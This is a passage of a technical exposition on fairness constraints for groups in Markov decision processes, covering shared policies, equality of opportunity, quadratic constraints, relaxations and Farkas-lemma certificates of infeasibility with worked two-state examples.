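A tolerance helps only a little. If everyone who reaches state 2 stays there, the gap between the groups is p/((1 + p)(3 + 2p)), so a tolerance of 0.05 allows a switching probability of up to about 0.21.

This matters for methods that pursue equality through a shared policy. Chi and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same rewards and the same policy, the gap between their returns is at most a certain distance between their distributions over states. Their algorithm therefore learns a shared policy and pushes the two distributions together. In the example, making the distributions equal this way would mean never switching. The algorithm only reduces the distance, though, and it gives each group its own feature extractor in front of the shared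 network. Both groups have the same policy over the learned features, but the policy can still differ between people from different groups who are in the same original state.

### Shared policies that remember the past

Memory doesn't change which occupancies a single group can achieve, but it can enlarge the set of occupancy pairs that two groups can achieve with a shared policy. Suppose everyone switches with probability ½ on the first step and then repeats that first choice whenever they are in state 1. Together, the two groups' occupancies are then exactly the midpoint in the table. A stationary policy can match either group's occupancy, but it must switch with probability 1/3 for one group and 3/8 for the other, so no shared stationary policy matches both.

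*Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the general result for one policy used in several models with the same start distribution. If the models differ only in their rewards, the combinations of total rewards that policies can achieve form a polytope, and stationary policies can achieve every point in it. If the transition probabilities differ, the set of combinations that stationary policies can achieve may not be convex, but the set is always convex when policies can use memory.

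In its example, γ is ½ and there are two actions. The first is worth 1 in model A and does nothing in model B, and the second is worth 4 in model B and does nothing in model A. A stationary policy that picks each action with probability ½ gets 2/3 in A and 8/3 in B. A policy that tosses a coin to choose the first action and then takes the other gets 3/4 in A and 3 in B, which is better in both.

The best policy can be hard to find even when the set is convex, because describing the set can take far too many inequalities. For example, maximising the average reward over two models with different transitions is NP-hard, even when the policy may use its whole history.

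Hiding the group from the lender is also less effective when the lender has memory. In the example, only members of group β ever try to switch and fail, so a lender that remembers a failed attempt knows the group. Even this knowledge doesn't make equal time in state 2 possible. Anyone in state 2 spends at least half of their remaining discounted time there, counting the current step, while a member of group β in state 1 can expect to spend at most 0.4 of theirs there. Each failed attempt therefore reduces group β's expected time in state 2 relative to the other group's, and since the same rule applies to both groups after a success, group β can't make up the difference later.

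Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, determines how hard it is to find a shared stationary policy that minimises the larger of two expected costs, given two sets of transition probabilities and a fixed number of steps. If we treat the two sets as two groups, the proof takes any list of whole numbers and gives each number w its own round of the process. At the first decision, "left" adds a cost of w for group α and none for group β, and "right" does the reverse.

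Tossing a fair coin every time would split the total equally, so Li adds a second decision, which only the group that paid w reaches. There "left" costs group α another 1, and "right" costs group β another 1. If the shared policy chooses left with probability a and then with probability b, the groups' expected costs in that round are

a(w + b) and (1 − a)(w + 1 − b).

Their sum is w + ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals w only if one of a and b is 0 and the other is 1. Randomising at the first decision therefore always raises the sum above w. Both groups can keep their costs at or below half of the total exactly when the list splits into two parts with equal sums. For example, 1, 2 and 3 can be split this way because 1 + 2 = 3, but 1, 2 and 4 cannot. Deciding whether a list splits this way is NP-complete, so deciding whether any shared policy meets one cost limit per group is NP-hard.

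Li also constructs a three-stage example in which one randomised policy has a worst-case cost of 0 and every nearby policy is worse, but the best policy has a worst-case cost of −1. An algorithm that improves a shared policy by small steps can get stuck at the policy with cost 0. This doesn't happen when there is only one set of transition probabilities.

### Equality of opportunity

Equality of opportunity compares only qualified people. Let Q be the discounted time that a group spends in states where its members are qualified, and let A be the part of that time in which they get the favourable decision. Both are linear in the group's occupancy, but the requirement is

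A_α / Q_α = A_β / Q_β, or A_α Q_β = A_β Q_α.

In the two-state example, suppose the qualified people are those in state 1 and "switch" is the favourable decision, such as a place on a training course. Then A/Q is the probability of switching in state 1. The rates at the midpoint in the table are 1/3 and 3/8, so equality of opportunity isn't linear either.

This problem does not arise with a single round of decisions, because the number of qualified applicants is fixed before the lender decides, so Q is a known number. Over several rounds, the lender's decisions change who is qualified later. In synthetic data that Deng and colleagues use, a person is qualified at the next step with probability 0.6 after an approval and 0.4 after a denial.

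With several rounds, a group's rate can be computed by averaging the rates from each round or by dividing the totals. Suppose a group has 10 qualified applicants in the first year, who all get loans, and 90 in the second year, 9 of whom get loans. The average of the yearly rates is 55%, but only 19 of the 100 qualified applicants get a loan. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a criterion called Equal Long-term Benefit Rate, which adds up the supply of favourable decisions and the demand for them over time before dividing. With discounting, this is the ratio A/Q above.

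*Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), which introduced the criterion, reduces the gap with policy gradients, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that improves the result. The method works on large problems and had the lowest bias of the methods tested in the paper. But it is a local search, so if a gap remains, another policy might still close it.

### Qualifications that the lender cannot see

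The model of Deng and colleagues has another source of products. An applicant's state is a pair (f,y), where f is a feature such as a credit score and y is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not. The lender sees only f. An occupancy program that ignored this would happily approve exactly the qualified applicants. The policy has to give both kinds of applicant with the same feature the same chance of approval, so the program needs the row

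xₜ((f,1),approve) / xₜ(f,1) = xₜ((f,0),approve) / xₜ(f,0)

for each group, feature value and step t. This is the shared-policy equation again, except that it hides the qualification instead of the group. Demographic parity needs this row as well, and equality of opportunity adds its own ratios, one comparison per step.

The result is a quadratically constrained program, in which the objective is linear and some constraints contain products of two variables. The authors' experiment with FICO credit scores has two groups, five score levels and eight steps, which gives 320 occupancy variables and 80 quadratic equations. They note that such programs are NP-hard in general and use Gurobi, a commercial solver, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

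In that experiment the quadratic rows aren't strictly necessary. The simulation draws each person's qualification afresh at every step, with a probability ρ(f) that depends only on their group and current score. Under any policy that looks only at f, qualified people therefore make up a fixed share of those with each score, and the linear rows

(1 − ρ(f)) xₜ((f,1),a) = ρ(f) xₜ((f,0),a) for each action a

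say the same thing. The learning algorithm can't use this directly, because it estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and the estimates won't have this structure exactly. If qualification persisted from step to step, the mix of people at each score would depend on past decisions, and the products would be unavoidable.

Hidden groups and hidden qualifications are both cases of partial observation, where the decision maker sees only some signal about the state. A memoryless policy uses only the current signal. Müller and Montúfar prove that the occupancies of memoryless policies are the points of the usual polytope that satisfy certain polynomial equations and inequalities. Their simplest case is a "blind controller", which sees nothing and must use the same action probabilities in every state. With two actions, its equations are the same cross-products as for a shared policy.

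Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, count (|S| − |O|)(|A| − 1) quadratic equations for a problem with |S| states, |O| signals and |A| actions, when each state always produces the same signal. The count applies to a shared policy if we treat the two groups as one MDP whose state includes the label. With 10,000 states per group and two actions, the combined MDP has 20,000 states and 10,000 signals, so the program gains 10,000 quadratic equations, whereas parity added one linear row.

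### Limits that must hold from a state onward

An ordinary cost limit applies to the average cost from the start, so low costs early on can offset high costs later. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a stricter limit, under which the expected discounted cost after every possible history must stay within a bound θ(s) that depends on the current state s. For example, a robot that enters a crowded room must meet the room's safety limit from then on, however uneventful its journey there was.

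Suppose that whenever a member of group α is in state 1, the expected share of their remaining time spent in state 2 must be at most ¼. The policy that switches with probability ⅓ at every step in state 1 satisfies this, because the expected future is the same at every step spent there. The policy "stay once, switch, then stay" violates it, because after the first step the person is in state 1 and will spend half of their remaining time in state 2. The two policies have the same occupancy, so no constraint on x, linear or not, can allow one and rule out the other.

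For stationary policies, x determines the future from each visited state, but a limit on the cost from state s becomes a shared-policy constraint. We can add a second block of flow equations for a process that starts in s and put a linear cost limit on it. Both blocks must then use the same policy, and this requirement again introduces products of variables, which are not linear.

Gan and Mandal show that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy under such limits is NP-hard, for any discount factor. Stationary policies can also earn much less than policies with memory. In their example, the process starts in state A or B with equal probability and moves to state C, where the decision maker either takes a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 or does nothing, and the process ends. The cost from A onward can be at most 0, and the cost from B or C onward at most 1. A stationary policy chooses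 the same way in C wherever the process started, so it must always do nothing and earns 0. A policy with memory can take the reward only when the process started in B, and earns γ/2.

Policies with memory are also easier to compute. The algorithm works out, for each state, which pairs of future reward and future cost a feasible policy can deliver. The decision maker keeps a target pair, much like the remaining allowance in a constrained MDP, and at each step uses it to set the action probabilities and a new target pair for each possible next state. In polynomial time, this gives a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and which exceeds each limit by at most δ. So if limits must hold from every state onward, the problem is hard because the policy is required to be stationary.

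### Ways around the products

If a ratio's denominator doesn't depend on the policy, the ratio is linear and the linear program is exact. For example, a group's share of the population doesn't depend on the policy if labels never change, and neither does the number of qualified people if qualification changes independently of the lender's decisions.

If the denominators do depend on the policy, fixing the common rate makes equality of opportunity linear. Choose a number c and require

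A_α = cQ_α and A_β = cQ_β.

Then solve the program for many values of c and keep the best. To see this in the example, bring back the shortage of capital, which limits the population's average time in state 2 to 0.4. Without a fairness requirement, the best average reward was 1.325. With equal rates:

| Common rate c | α: time in state 2 | β: time in state 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 1.229 |
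| 0.7 | 0.412 | 0.318 | 1.285 |
| 0.8 | 0.444 | 0.348 | 1.309 |
| 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.326 | 1.143 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.950 |

At the two highest rates, so many people reach state 2 that some members of group β have to leave it again, which wastes the steps they spend moving. A coarse grid misses the true optimum of 1.312, which occurs at a rate of about 0.813.

Intervals close the gap between grid points. Instead of fixing the rate, require both groups' rates to lie between two numbers l and h:

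lQ_z ≤ A_z ≤ hQ_z for each group z.

These rows are still linear, and every pair of policies with a common rate between l and h satisfies them. For the interval from 0.8 to 0.9, the best reward is 1.313, with rates of 0.825 for group α and 0.8 for group β. No other interval of width 0.1 gives more than 1.309. From these ten linear programs, we know that the exact optimum is between 1.309 and 1.313. If all ten had been infeasible, no pair of policies would have had equal rates.

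This works well with one rate to fix, or perhaps two. With a separate requirement at each of eight steps, dividing each step's rate into ten intervals would produce 100 million programs. A shared policy has a rate to fix in every state, so the method amounts to trying every policy on a grid.

Another approach is to solve a relaxation, an easier program that allows every solution the original allows and possibly more. The simplest relaxation drops the quadratic rows. Its optimum is an upper bound on the original's optimum. If it is infeasible, so is the original, and Farkas' lemma can certify this. If its optimal solution satisfies the dropped rows, that solution is also optimal for the original.

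However, a relaxation's bound can be loose, and the relaxation can be feasible when the original problem is not. In the example with equal time in state 2, dropping the shared-policy rows gives a bound of 1.30, while the true value is 1.00. If we also require both groups to spend at least a tenth of their time in state 2, the relaxation has many solutions but the original has none.

A tighter relaxation keeps some information about each product. Replace uv by a new variable w, and suppose we know that u ≥ l and v ≥ m. Then (u − l)(v − m) can't be negative, which gives the linear inequality

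w ≥ mu + lv − lm.

Upper limits on u and v give three more inequalities of this kind. The narrower the ranges of u and v, the closer w must be to the true product, so a solver can split the ranges into pieces and bound each piece separately. Splitting can settle the question to any tolerance, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the number of products.

When a good policy is enough without a proof, a local solver can work on the polynomial program directly. Müller and Montúfar did this for mazes with up to 199 states, in which the agent sees only the eight neighbouring cells. With a discount factor of 0.9999, their method achieved about as much reward as two alternatives and took less time. However, a local solver can return a policy that is only locally optimal, and it may fail to find a feasible point even when one exists.

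## How does Farkas' lemma decide whether a solution exists?

If a solver returns two policies that treat two groups equally, anyone can check them by computing their occupancies, but if it returns nothing, either no such pair exists or the solver missed it. When every constraint is linear, Farkas' lemma resolves this ambiguity by guaranteeing that an infeasible system has a short proof of its infeasibility, consisting of one number for each row.

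### The lemma and its proof

Let A be a matrix with m rows and n columns, and let b be a list of m numbers. By Farkas' lemma, exactly one of the following exists:

- a solution x ≥ 0 of Ax = b;
- a list y of m numbers with Aᵀy ≥ 0 and b·y < 0.

The entries of y are multipliers for the rows and can have either sign. If we multiply each equation by its multiplier and add the results, every variable has a coefficient that is zero or positive, while the right side is negative. No non-negative x can satisfy this equation, so y is an infeasibility certificate. For example, take the equations 2x₁ = 2 and x₁ + x₂ = 0. The multipliers y = (−1, 2) give 2x₂ = −2, which is impossible for x₂ ≥ 0.

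One line shows that x and y cannot both exist:

0 ≤ (Aᵀy)·x = y·(Ax) = y·b < 0.

It is harder to show that a certificate exists whenever there is no solution. Ax is a sum of the columns of A, weighted by the entries of x. All the sums with non-negative weights form a cone, and Ax = b has a non-negative solution exactly when b lies in the cone. In the small example, the columns are (2, 1) and (0, 1), the cone is the wedge between them, and b = (2, 0) lies below the wedge.

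Suppose that b is outside the cone. Let v be the point of the cone nearest to b, and let y = v − b. Adding a small multiple λ of any column a to v gives another point of the cone, which can't be nearer to b. Therefore

|y + λa|² ≥ |y|², or 2y·a + λ|a|² ≥ 0.

As λ shrinks to zero, this leaves y·a ≥ 0 for every column a, so Aᵀy ≥ 0. Moving v slightly towards the origin also keeps it inside the cone, so the same argument with −v in place of a gives y·v ≤ 0. Since b = v − y, we get b·y = v·y − |y|² ≤ −|y|² < 0. In the example, the nearest point is (1.6, 0.8), so y = (−0.4, 0.8), which is 0.4 times the multipliers used above.

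This argument needs a nearest point to exist, so the cone must be closed, meaning that it contains every point that its own points approach. Kager (2022) proves that it is in *A short simple proof of closedness of convex cones and Farkas' lemma*. Each point of the cone can be written as λAu, where λ ≥ 0 and u ≥ 0 has length 1 and uses as few columns of A as possible. If a sequence of such points converges, some subsequence of the vectors u converges to a vector u*, also of length 1. Au* can't be zero, because we could then subtract a multiple of u* from one of the vectors u and get the same Au with fewer columns, contradicting the choice of u. The factors λ therefore also converge along this subsequence, so the limit of the points is a nonnegative multiple of Au*, which lies in the cone.

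Cones with infinitely many generating vectors need not be closed. Pouchol, Trélat and Zhang (2026), in *Generalisation of Farkas' lemma beyond closedness*, give the example of all non-negative multiples of points in a disc of radius 1 centred at (1, 0). The disc touches the vertical axis only at the origin, so the cone consists of the origin and everything to the right of the axis. The point b = (0, 1) is outside the cone, so there is no solution. There is no certificate either, because a certificate y must have a non-negative product with every point in the cone and a negative product with b. Only y = (t, 0) with t ≥ 0 meets the first condition, and then b·y = 0.

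Their replacement test works even when the cone is not closed. A solution exists if and only if there is a constant C such that, for every y, −b·y is at most C times the largest amount by which y violates the sign conditions on the generating set. In the disc example, y = (1, −0.01) gives −b·y = 0.01 with a violation of only about 0.00005. The ratio grows without limit as y approaches (1, 0), so no C works and no solution exists. An MDP with a continuous credit score as its state could need this kind of test, but one with finitely many states and actions does not, because its cone is always closed.

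### Inequalities

Slack variables extend the lemma to inequalities, whose multipliers must then be non-negative. If a variable can have either sign, its coefficient in the combined row must be zero, because the variable is the difference of two non-negative variables whose columns are negatives of each other.

| System to solve | Infeasibility certificate |
|---|---|
| Ax = b, x ≥ 0 | Aᵀy ≥ 0, b·y < 0 |
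| Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0 | Aᵀy ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, b·y < 0 |
| Ax ≤ b, x of any sign | Aᵀy = 0, y ≥ 0, b·y < 0 |
| Ax = b, Bx ≤ c, x ≥ 0 | Aᵀy + Bᵀq ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, b·y + c·q < 0 |

The mixed system in the last row applies to flow equations combined with cost limits or tolerances. According to Border's *Inequalities and alternatives* (2020), this mixed version is the one Gyula Farkas proved in 1902. Some authors replace y with −y, which gives the equivalent conditions Aᵀy ≤ 0 and b·y > 0.

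### The link to duality

Checking whether Ax = b has a solution x ≥ 0 is a linear program with a zero objective, and its dual is to minimise b·y subject to Aᵀy ≥ 0. If there is a certificate, meaning a y with Aᵀy ≥ 0 and b·y < 0, then scaling it up lowers the dual objective without limit, so the primal is infeasible. If there is no certificate, the dual optimum is 0, attained at y = 0, and by strong duality a feasible x exists.

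The derivation also runs the other way, as Ahmadi and Hall (2017), in *ORF 523 Lecture 5*, show. Suppose the program "maximise c·x subject to Ax = b, x ≥ 0" has a finite optimum p. Strong duality requires a y with Aᵀy ≥ c and b·y ≤ p. If there were none, the lemma would supply a list x̃ ≥ 0 and a number λ ≥ 0 with

Ax̃ = λb and c·x̃ > λp.

If λ is positive, x̃/λ is feasible and has a value above p, which is impossible. If λ is zero, adding x̃ to an optimal solution gives a feasible solution with a higher value, which is also impossible.

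A question about an optimal value is therefore a feasibility question with one more row. In the two-group example where switching succeeds for group β two times in three, the best average reward under equal time in state 2 is 1.30. Is there an equal pair that earns at least 1.31? Adding the row "reward ≥ 1.31" makes the system infeasible, and the dual solution is the certificate. It has w = ½ on the coupling row, v_α = (1, 2), v_β = (1.6, 4) and a multiplier of 1 on the reward row. The right sides combine to

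½ × (1 + 1.6) − 1.31 = −0.01.

### The certificate for two groups

Now let A hold group α's flow rows, group β's flow rows and the coupling row G_α − G_β = 0. The certificate consists of one number v_α(s) for each of group α's states, one number v_β(s) for each of group β's states, and a single number w for the coupling row. Let g_α and g_β be the benefit in the two groups, usually the same function. Each column of A gives one inequality:

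v_α(s) − γ Σₛ′ P_α(s′|s,a) v_α(s′) + w g_α(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a,
v_β(s) − γ Σₛ′ P_β(s′|s,a) v_β(s′) − w g_β(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

The only non-zero right sides are the start terms of the flow rows, so the condition b·y < 0 becomes

(1 − γ) [ Σₛ μ_α(s)v_α(s) + Σₛ μ_β(s)v_β(s) ] < 0.

These inequalities are the constraints of the value program, with reward −w g_α for group α and +w g_β for group β. For example, rearranging group α's inequality gives v_α(s) ≥ −w g_α(s,a) + γ Σ P_α v_α(s′). Any feasible solution of the value program is at least as large as the optimal values in every state, so v_α and v_β are at least as large as the optimal values for their groups' rewards.

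So the left side of the last condition is at least

max(−wG_α) + max(wG_β),

where each maximum runs over that group's policies. Taking the optimal values themselves for v_α and v_β attains this bound. A certificate with a given w therefore exists exactly when the sum of the two maxima is negative.

If w = 0, both rewards are zero and the sum is 0, so there is no certificate. The flow equations alone are therefore always feasible, as expected, because every policy has an occupancy. Any proof of infeasibility must use the coupling row.

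### Two intervals

The values of G_α that group α's policies can achieve form an interval, from a smallest value l_α to a largest value h_α, because G_α is linear on a polytope. Group β's interval runs from l_β to h_β. The sign of w determines which ends matter:

- If w > 0, the sum of the maxima is w(h_β − l_α), which is negative exactly when all of group β's interval lies below group α's.
- If w < 0, the sum is |w|(h_α − l_β), which is negative exactly when all of group α's interval lies below group β's.

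A single equality constraint between the two groups' benefits cannot be met exactly when the intervals of benefit they can reach do not overlap. We can check this by solving four unconstrained MDPs, which find the maximum and minimum benefit in each group. For groups with 10,000 states each, this replaces one linear program with 40,000 variables by four separate problems with 20,000 variables each.

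We could also have reached this result without Farkas' lemma, by checking whether the two intervals share a value. If they share a value c, we can build a policy with benefit c for each group by mixing the occupancies of its two extreme policies, with weight (c − l)/(h − l) on the one that reaches h. (If h = l, any policy will do.) The resulting pair of policies is feasible, but it may not earn the most reward.

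The lemma also gives a proof that someone else can check without solving any MDP. The values v_α and v_β don't have to be exactly optimal, because every list that satisfies the inequalities bounds the benefits of all policies. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) uses the same property to certify bounds on a system's chance of reaching a goal.

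Wen and colleagues use an example where both intervals are single points to prove that a fair policy need not exist. The discount factor is ½. Majority members receive 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, so their average is ½ whatever the decision maker does. Minority members never receive anything, so their average is 0. If the majority is group α, a certificate is w = 1, with v_α = −1 at the start and −2 afterwards, and v_β = 0 everywhere. The start terms then add up to ½ × (−1) = −½.

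In a variant of this example, one of the minority's two actions leads to a benefit of 2 on every later step. A deterministic policy then gives the minority an average of 0 or 1, and neither matches ½. The interval from 0 to 1 contains ½, and choosing each action with probability ½ gives that average. The interval test therefore determines whether a randomised solution exists, but an overlap doesn't guarantee a deterministic one.

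### An infeasible example

Group α, from the basic two-state example, starts in state 1, and its "switch" always works. Group β starts in state 2. Its "switch" always works in state 1, but its attempts to leave state 2 succeed half the time. Again γ = ½, and both groups must spend the same discounted share of time in state 2.

Group α can spend any share of its time there from 0 to ½. Group β spends all its time there if it never leaves. It spends the least time there if it tries to leave at every step and then stays in state 1. That smallest share x satisfies x = ½ + ½ × ½x, so x = ⅔. The intervals [0, ½] and [⅔, 1] don't overlap, so no pair of policies satisfies the requirement.

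Since group α's interval is the lower one, w must be negative, and we can take w = −1. Then v_α holds the largest discounted totals of time in state 2. Group α gets 2 if it starts there and stays, and ½ × 2 = 1 from state 1, so v_α = (1, 2). For group β, time in state 2 counts as a cost. State 1 is worth 0, and state 2 is worth −1 + ¼v_β(2), so v_β = (0, −4/3). The start terms add up to

½ × [ v_α(1) + v_β(2) ] = ½ × (1 − 4/3) = −1/6.

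To verify the certificate, we check one inequality for each group, state and action:

| Group, state, action | v(s) | Minus γ × expected next v | Coupling term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, 1, stay | 1 | −½ | 0 | ½ |
| α, 1, switch | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| α, 2, stay | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| α, 2, switch | 2 | −½ | −1 | ½ |
| β, 1, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β, 1, switch | 0 | +⅔ | 0 | ⅔ |
| β, 2, stay | −4/3 | +⅔ | +1 | ⅓ |
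| β, 2, switch | −4/3 | +⅓ | +1 | 0 |

No total is negative, so the proof is complete. Scaling every multiplier by 3 removes their fractions and gives w = −3, v_α = (3, 6) and v_β = (0, −4), with start terms of −½. If all the data are rational, there is always a whole-number certificate, which a computer can check without rounding errors.

The totals also measure how far any pair of policies is from equality. If we combine only the flow rows, leaving out the coupling row, we get an equation that holds for every pair:

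G_β − G_α = 1/6 + ½x_α(1,stay) + ½x_α(2,switch) + ⅔x_β(1,switch) + ⅓x_β(2,stay).

The gap is at least 1/6, and it equals 1/6 only if both groups avoid the four actions with positive totals. If instead group α never switches and group β never leaves, then x_α(1,stay) = x_β(2,stay) = 1, and the gap is 1/6 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.

If the reward-maximising program is infeasible, its dual is either infeasible or unbounded (Williamson and Zayas-Caban, 2008, *ORIE 6300 Mathematical Programming I, Lecture 7*). Here the dual always has a feasible point, w = 0 with the ordinary optimal values, so it must be unbounded. For any t > 0, adding t times the certificate to a feasible point keeps it feasible and lowers the dual objective by t/6, so the objective can be made as low as we like.

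### How much tolerance is enough

A tolerance replaces the coupling equation by two inequalities, G_α − G_β ≤ ε and G_β − G_α ≤ ε. By the mixed version of the lemma, their multipliers q₁ and q₂ are non-negative. The number w in the columns is now q₁ − q₂, and the right side gains ε(q₁ + q₂). Lowering both multipliers by the same amount leaves w unchanged and reduces the right side, so the best certificate has one of them equal to zero. The condition for infeasibility becomes

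max(−wG_α) + max(wG_β) + ε|w| < 0,

which holds for some w exactly when the gap between the two intervals is larger than ε.

In the example, the right side is −1/6 + ε, so the smallest workable tolerance is 1/6. At that tolerance, exactly one pair of occupancies is feasible. Group α switches at once and stays in state 2, while group β tries to leave at every step until it reaches state 1, then stays there.

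A tolerance that is just large enough can greatly reduce the average reward. Suppose both groups earn the usual rewards, 1 for staying in state 1 and 3 for staying in state 2. With no requirement, group β would stay in state 2 and earn 3, and the average over both groups would be 2.25. At ε = 1/6, group β earns only ⅓, and the average is 0.92. Each additional 0.01 of tolerance raises the average by 0.04, until the requirement stops binding at ε = ½.

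### When the intervals touch

If group β's attempts to leave state 2 always succeed, it must spend at least ½ of its time there. The intervals are now [0, ½] for group α and [½, 1] for group β, so the two shares can be equal only at ½. The only feasible point has x_α(1,switch) = x_α(2,stay) = ½ for group α and x_β(2,switch) = x_β(1,stay) = ½ for group β, with an average reward of 1.

The multipliers that come closest to a certificate are w = −1, v_α = (1, 2) and v_β = (0, −1). They satisfy all eight inequalities, but the start terms add up to ½ × (1 − 1) = 0. This proves only that G_β is never smaller than G_α.

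Because that sum is zero, we can add any positive multiple of these multipliers to an optimal dual solution without changing its value. Every w ≤ −2.5 is therefore optimal for the coupling row's dual variable. With a positive tolerance, the optimal values of w would have a lower limit.

The touching case is also sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. If leaving succeeds with probability q, the smallest share of time that group β can spend in state 2 is 1/(1 + q). At q = 0.99 this is about 0.5025, so the intervals no longer meet and exact equality is impossible. A tolerance of 0.003 would make the problem feasible again.

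### Several equalities at once

Suppose that the groups must agree on K different benefits. Each group's policies now reach a set of points in K dimensions, and this set is a polytope, as Luo and Pappas prove for long-run averages. The same holds for discounted averages, because a linear map takes a polytope to a polytope. The coupling rows have K multipliers, which form a direction w, and a certificate exists if

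w·G_β < w·G_α for every pair of policies.

A hyperplane perpendicular to w strictly separates the two polytopes. Ahmadi and Hall prove that such a hyperplane exists for any two disjoint closed convex sets if at least one is bounded. The equalities are therefore infeasible exactly when the polytopes are disjoint.

Checking each benefit separately is not enough. Keep the touching example, and require the groups to have equal time in state 2 and equal average reward. Each requirement alone is feasible, since the time intervals share the value ½ and the reward intervals are [0, 1.5] and [0, 3]. The corners of the two polytopes are:

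| Group | State 1 | State 2 | Time in state 2 | Reward | Time minus a tenth of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | stay | either | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
| α | switch | stay | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| α | switch | switch | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| β | either | stay | 1 | 3 | 0.70 |
| β | stay | switch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| β | switch | switch | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The last column is at most 0.35 for group α and at least 0.45 for group β, so no pair of policies can agree on both time and reward. The certificate has multipliers −1 on the time row and 0.1 on the reward row, with v_α = (0.7, 1.4) and v_β = (0.2, −0.9). Its start terms sum to ½ × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.1.

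Testing a given direction w means solving two ordinary MDPs, one per group, with the K benefits weighted by −w in one and +w in the other. With one benefit there are two directions to test, but with two or more there are infinitely many, so we have to search for w, v_α and v_β together, which is again a linear program. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) uses the same idea to show when no policy can meet several targets for the probabilities of reaching different goals.

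Separate tolerances ε₁, …, ε_K loosen the constraints. A certificate that no solution exists must then include a direction w = (w₁, …, w_K) in which the gap between the polytopes exceeds ε₁|w₁| + … + ε_K|w_K|.

### Other rows that tie the groups together

A limit that applies within one group, such as a cap on its average cost, only shrinks that group's reachable set. The interval test still works, but finding the ends of the interval requires solving constrained MDPs. But if the limit is on the two groups' combined use of a resource, what one group can reach depends on what the other does.

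In the touching example, suppose that state 2 ties up capital, and the two groups together can spend an average of at most 0.4 of their time there. This limit alone is feasible. Group α can stay in state 1 and group β can leave at once, which gives an average of 0.25. Equal time alone is feasible too, at ½ each. Together they are infeasible, and the multipliers show why. Twice the capital limit is

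G_α + G_β ≤ 0.8,

and subtracting the equation G_α − G_β = 0 leaves 2G_β ≤ 0.8. But group β can't spend less than ½ of its time in state 2. The multipliers are 2 for the capital row and −1 for the coupling row, together with the values v_β = (0, −2) that prove the bound on group β's time. Group α's flow rows aren't needed, so v_α = (0, 0). The right sides add up to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

### Constraints that are not linear

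Farkas' lemma applies only to constraints that are linear in the occupancies, so it gives at most a partial test of whether a solution exists when the constraints require equality of opportunity or shared policies.

Equality of opportunity becomes a linear constraint once we fix the common rate c. Each group then has its own row, A = cQ, so we can test the groups separately if no other rows couple them. A group can achieve the rate c exactly when 0 lies between the smallest and largest values of A − cQ. A certificate that rules out one value of c doesn't rule out any other.

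For a shared policy, if a Farkas certificate shows that the problem has no solution even without its quadratic constraints, then the full problem has no solution either. The same applies to the program of Deng and colleagues, where the lender can't see who is qualified. If its linear constraints contradict each other, no policy can meet the limits on the gap in approval rates, whatever the lender can see.

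However, the full problem can be infeasible even when no certificate exists. The earlier example requires a shared policy, equal time in state 2, and at least a tenth of each group's time there. It has no solution, yet no combination of its linear rows yields a contradiction.

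## When is a fair pair of policies guaranteed to exist?

A guarantee covers a whole class of problems in advance, whereas the interval test checks one pair of groups at a time and requires first computing the range of benefits each group can reach. Wen and colleagues prove that in some MDPs no policy satisfies demographic parity, but that such a policy always exists if the benefit depends only on the action.

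In the counterexample described earlier, the majority's average benefit is ½ and the minority's is 0 under every policy. The benefit depends entirely on the state, so the decision maker can change it only by moving people between states. No action changes where majority members go, and minority members can be sent to only two states, neither of which gives any benefit.

### Benefits that depend only on the action

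Suppose that g(s,a) = g(a), as when the benefit is a loan and a loan counts the same for every applicant. Consider a policy that ignores the state and takes action a with probability π(a) everywhere. Its occupancy is x(s)π(a), and the shares x(s) sum to 1, so

G = Σₛ,ₐ g(a) x(s) π(a) = Σₐ g(a) π(a).

The average does not depend on the start distribution, the transition probabilities or the discount factor, so it is the same for both groups, which completes the proof.

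It also shows that the two groups' intervals are identical. Every G is an average of the numbers g(a), so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them, and a policy can reach either end by always taking the action with that value. For loans, both intervals run from 0 to 1. A policy that ignores the state also gives the same average to any part of the population defined by starting states. This includes every intersection of groups, as well as the people who are qualified at the start, whom Wen and colleagues compare in their definition of equality of opportunity.

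A weaker condition is enough. Suppose the decision maker can give the same expected benefit c in every state of both groups:

Σₐ π(a|s) g(s,a) = c for every s.

People then get an average benefit of c at every step, whichever states they visit. Such a policy exists exactly when some value c lies within the range of benefits available in every state. If a denial is worth 0 to everyone, c = 0 works, however much the value of a loan varies between applicants. No c works when the benefit is time in state 2, as in the two-state example, because the benefit is then 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2.

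Wen and colleagues use this condition as a baseline for a decision maker who allows for the worst possible changes in people's states. In their loan simulation, it gave policies that were fair but performed poorly.

### A common approval rate at every step

Deng and colleagues require equality between the groups at each step, and in their appendix on feasibility they propose approving everyone. Both groups then have an approval rate of 1 at every step, which satisfies stepwise demographic parity. The rate among qualified people is also 1, which satisfies equality of opportunity, provided qualified people occur with positive probability.

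Any other rate also works. Suppose the lender approves each applicant at step t with probability qₜ, regardless of group or score. The approval rate is then qₜ in both groups, overall and among qualified applicants, because the draw is independent of the applicant's state. The rate can change over time, for example from 0.9 one year to 0.2 the next. These policies use neither the group nor the hidden qualification, so they also satisfy the quadratic equations that make the full program hard.

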